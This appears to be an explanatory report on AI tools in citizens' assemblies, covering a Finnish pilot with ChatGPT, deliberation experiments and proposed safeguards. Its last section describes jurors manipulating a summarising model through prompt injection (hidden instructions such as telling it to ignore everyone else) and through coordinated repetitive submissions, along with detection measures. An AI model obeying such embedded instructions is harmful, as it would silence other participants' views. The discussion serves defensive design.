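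Grouping recommendations looks safer than condensing facts. If the model puts a recommendation under the wrong heading, participants can still read it and move it, but if it drops a fact, somebody has to notice that it is missing. The ratings are inconclusive. Moderators thought the recommendations were better than the facts, while participants found them less useful and less accurate, and Jäske and colleagues caution against comparing ratings from different meetings.

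Opinions of the model fell during the jury and had partly recovered by the end. On a scale from harmful (0) to useful (10), participants' average rating of its use fell from 6.9 after the first meeting to 5.8 after the third, then rose to 6.7 after the last. Moderators' ratings fell much further, from 8.2 to 3.6, before rising to 6.1. Both groups finished near the midpoint on whether such assemblies should use more or less AI. Moderators thought the model had saved some time but were unsure what else it had added.

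The detailed account suggests that participants had the final say on every sentence of the statement but started some of them from ChatGPT's wording. The text gives AI a smaller role, saying that participants wrote the whole statement and that AI only condensed questions and grouped preliminary facts and recommendations. This leaves out the step in which ChatGPT condensed the facts. The research report's abstract, which ChatGPT wrote and the researchers checked and edited, gives AI a larger role, saying that it helped draft the statement.

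The organisers never asked ChatGPT for a complete statement that everyone might endorse, so the assembly did not test a system like the Habermas Machine. There was also no parallel assembly working without AI for comparison. In a conference abstract in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe the assembly as a pilot for finding the best way to divide work between participants, facilitators and AI. The main lesson for dividing that work is that the model helped more with organising text than with deciding what to leave out. Other assemblies have given models less of a role in writing the statement. At the MIT student assembly, for instance, Poole-Dayan and colleagues used them to trace ideas, while the students wrote the recommendations.

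### What jurors may lose if they don't write

Even an excellent draft from a language model might deprive a jury of practice in deliberating. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, published by DemocracyNext, that assemblies also exist to build people's capacity to deliberate. They name seven "muscles" that grow with practice and weaken without it: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

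The argument relies on the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability when they stop using it, as people who have trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It is competitive if the ability fades. Chwalisz and colleagues class consensus generators as competitive because they combine people's views without the people having to meet. Jurors then get no practice in sharing their feelings, tolerating conflict or taking in what others have been through. Jurors who receive a model's summary of "what you said" also miss the work of making sense of their discussion together. Practitioners told Chwalisz and colleagues that such summaries put a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own ideas.

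Chwalisz and colleagues object most to automating the sense-making itself. They think participants lose almost nothing when transcription and translation are automated. An automated first summary that participants go on to revise replaces some work that would have been useful for them to do, but this may be worth it when time is short. By this reasoning, ChatGPT's grouping of the Finnish recommendations was probably acceptable, but a finished statement that jurors only rate would not be.

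They acknowledge that their classification is mostly based on reasoning done before there was evidence to test it. The Finnish results suggest one correction. The paper lists filtering and prioritising citizens' questions for experts as a complementary use, but in Finland this filtering removed some of the most critical questions. The paper does say elsewhere that participants should get to scrutinise the filtered list, but the Finnish organisers did not let them do so for the questions on energy advice.

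Whether the argument should persuade a jury's sponsor depends on what the jury is for. A council that wants advice on a bus timetable may care more about the quality of the recommendation than about developing twenty people's skills. A few days of practice may not have lasting effects on those skills either. Chwalisz and colleagues leave open what to do if a tool produces a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written. They also concede that a tool can replace one skill and free people to learn another, as a calculator does for someone learning advanced mathematics. Jurors could use the time saved on wording to debate the issues.

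Researchers could test the central claim directly. They could have some juries draft with a model and others without, then ask all of them to write a second text unaided. If the juries that had used the model did worse, drafting with it would have deprived them of practice they needed.

### AI before and during the discussion

A model can also prompt people to think without writing anything for them. In some Japanese deliberations, participants hear an expert and then use an app called Cartographer to work out what they think and what they don't yet understand. Each table reviews the results on a screen before talking.

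*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a similar idea. The researchers recruited 1,465 people in the United States and analysed the 1,173 who completed the study, in 391 groups of three. Each person read about one policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Then, for seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot asked people what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral. The groups then discussed the policy by text chat.

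The researchers scored each message for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counter-arguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had started on opposite sides, where chatbot groups scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than video groups. In the 88 groups without opposing views, scores were similar after all three activities.

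Writing alone did not improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. This is a reason for caution about procedures like the Habermas Machine's, which begin with private written opinions. Before the discussion began, 30% of chatbot users had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of those who watched the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, so the chatbot seems to have led people to do some of their rethinking earlier rather than pushed them towards a particular view.

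The scores may be biased because Gemma, the language model that assigned them, had also acted as the chatbot. It might have scored messages higher when they used the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The groups never had to agree on a text, so it is unknown whether better discussion would have led to a better statement.

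*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports early findings from another experiment, which shows what can go wrong when an AI speaks for a participant. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" who shared a view and one "junior" who did not, and gave them decisions of the kind a company might face. Some groups had no AI. In others, an AI posted its own arguments against the majority. In the rest, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it paraphrased and posted among its own arguments so that nobody could tell them apart.

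Juniors took part more when the AI relayed their messages, but they felt less safe speaking up and were less satisfied. The seniors tended to dismiss anything the AI posted because no person had said it, so the juniors saw their views ignored. When the AI posted only its own arguments, juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied. Neither version changed the outcome much, as about 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference in every condition.

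Jurors have no formal ranks, and the study had only 24 groups divided among three conditions, but the finding still matters for any system that turns private opinions into anonymous text. Anonymity protects a nervous juror from hostility, but it also prevents others from learning that someone in the room holds the view and can explain it. A jury could let each person see how the draft presents their point before they decide whether to claim it aloud.

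### Safeguards and the failures they address

**Links from sentences to opinions** would help jurors spot proposals that nobody made, such as the education campaign that a model added to an early statement on speed limits. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a method that splits the statement into clauses and looks for opinions with a similar meaning. Similarity doesn't prove influence, so the program also removes an opinion, generates the text again and checks whether the clause changes. Jurors could then look up which opinions led to a clause, or which clauses their own opinion affected.

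The method is only a proposal, and jurors would lose some privacy. If a clause about driving to the pharmacy links to one opinion, a jury of 20 will probably guess whose it is, so jurors would need to agree beforehand who may see the links. They would also need access to the summary itself. People Powered's *Using AI after a participatory process finishes* notes that many platforms show AI analysis only to the organisers.

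**A right to amend or reject the text** addresses wording that is accurate but too vague. The same proposal imagines 200 people discussing transport, 12 of whom want wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 challenges the clause, and the model offers alternatives from which that person can choose. Each participant gets a basic allowance of three challenges per round, with more for those in small groups:

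challenges = 3 + 2(1 − p)

where p is the group's share of all participants. The 12 people, with a share of 6%, would get 4.88 challenges each, and members of a group with a 60% share would get 3.8. The rule therefore gives a small minority only about one more challenge than a majority. Forcing the whole group to reconsider would take a larger number, for example 20% of active participants, or four people in a jury of 20. A single juror with an unusual but important objection would still depend on others.

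Facilitators could also veto any output if they gave a reason, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that jurors have the final say. Jurors who reject a draft need enough time to write their own. The Finnish participants could edit the condensed facts, but they didn't have enough time to do it well.

**Several drafts** make it less likely that one version will set the terms of the discussion. A Finnish moderator suggested running the same prompt a few times and having a person choose the best and most varied result. If the moderator chooses, though, their own preferences will shape the text. It would be better to give the model different instructions, like the three in the example about smoking at home, and show the jurors all the results.

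**A minority report** makes disagreement visible even when most jurors endorse the main statement. Dissenters should write it themselves, because a model that left their reason out of the main statement might also weaken it in the report. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* would also require a line in the main statement naming any remaining conflict, which would make it harder for sponsors to quote the agreement without the dispute.

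**Published prompts** let outsiders check whether the organisers' instructions caused an omission. The Finnish researchers printed theirs, and the one for the first meeting told ChatGPT to list the main themes that recurred in the questions, then write up to nine questions based on those themes. A question that only one group asked could easily be left out. The model may have been biased towards polite questions, but the instruction alone could explain why some of the critical ones disappeared. Asking the model to keep any question that challenged an expert might have helped.

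Publishing the prompts works only if they are complete. The published prompt for the facts includes the instruction to group them but omits the instruction to condense them to ten. Even a complete prompt doesn't show how a company trained its model, and Jäske and colleagues acknowledge that they could not be sure ChatGPT relied only on the material they supplied. They recommend open-source models partly for this reason.

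### Coordinated and strategic input

Random selection gives a jury some protection against manipulation, since a lobby group can't fill it with supporters or fake accounts. But jurors can still try to influence the model. One might exaggerate an opinion to pull a compromise in their direction, or hide an instruction in it, such as telling the model to ignore everyone else, which is called prompt injection. Several jurors could also submit the same argument in slightly different words, perhaps after a campaign group supplied it.

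A prompt like the Finnish one would reward that last tactic. If four of 20 jurors agreed to mention the same tax exemption, it would count as a recurring theme, while a serious objection from one independent juror would not.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* suggests using software to detect hidden instructions, set aside the messages that contain them for review, and flag unusually rapid or repetitive submissions. These checks suit large online consultations better than juries, where each person may write only one opinion. Another test adds paraphrases of existing opinions to see whether the links between clauses and sources change. If they do, someone could gain credit for a clause by imitating another person's words. According to the paper, a determined participant might still get past all of these measures.

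Similar opinions are also weak evidence of manipulation. Four jurors may want the same exemption because they heard the same witness, and deleting their opinions as duplicates would silence them. Jurors should therefore know what the software flags and be able to appeal. The organisers could also generate one draft from all the opinions and another that counts near-identical ones once, then show the jurors both. None of the checks would catch exaggeration, which a juror can best expose by questioning whoever wrote the opinion.
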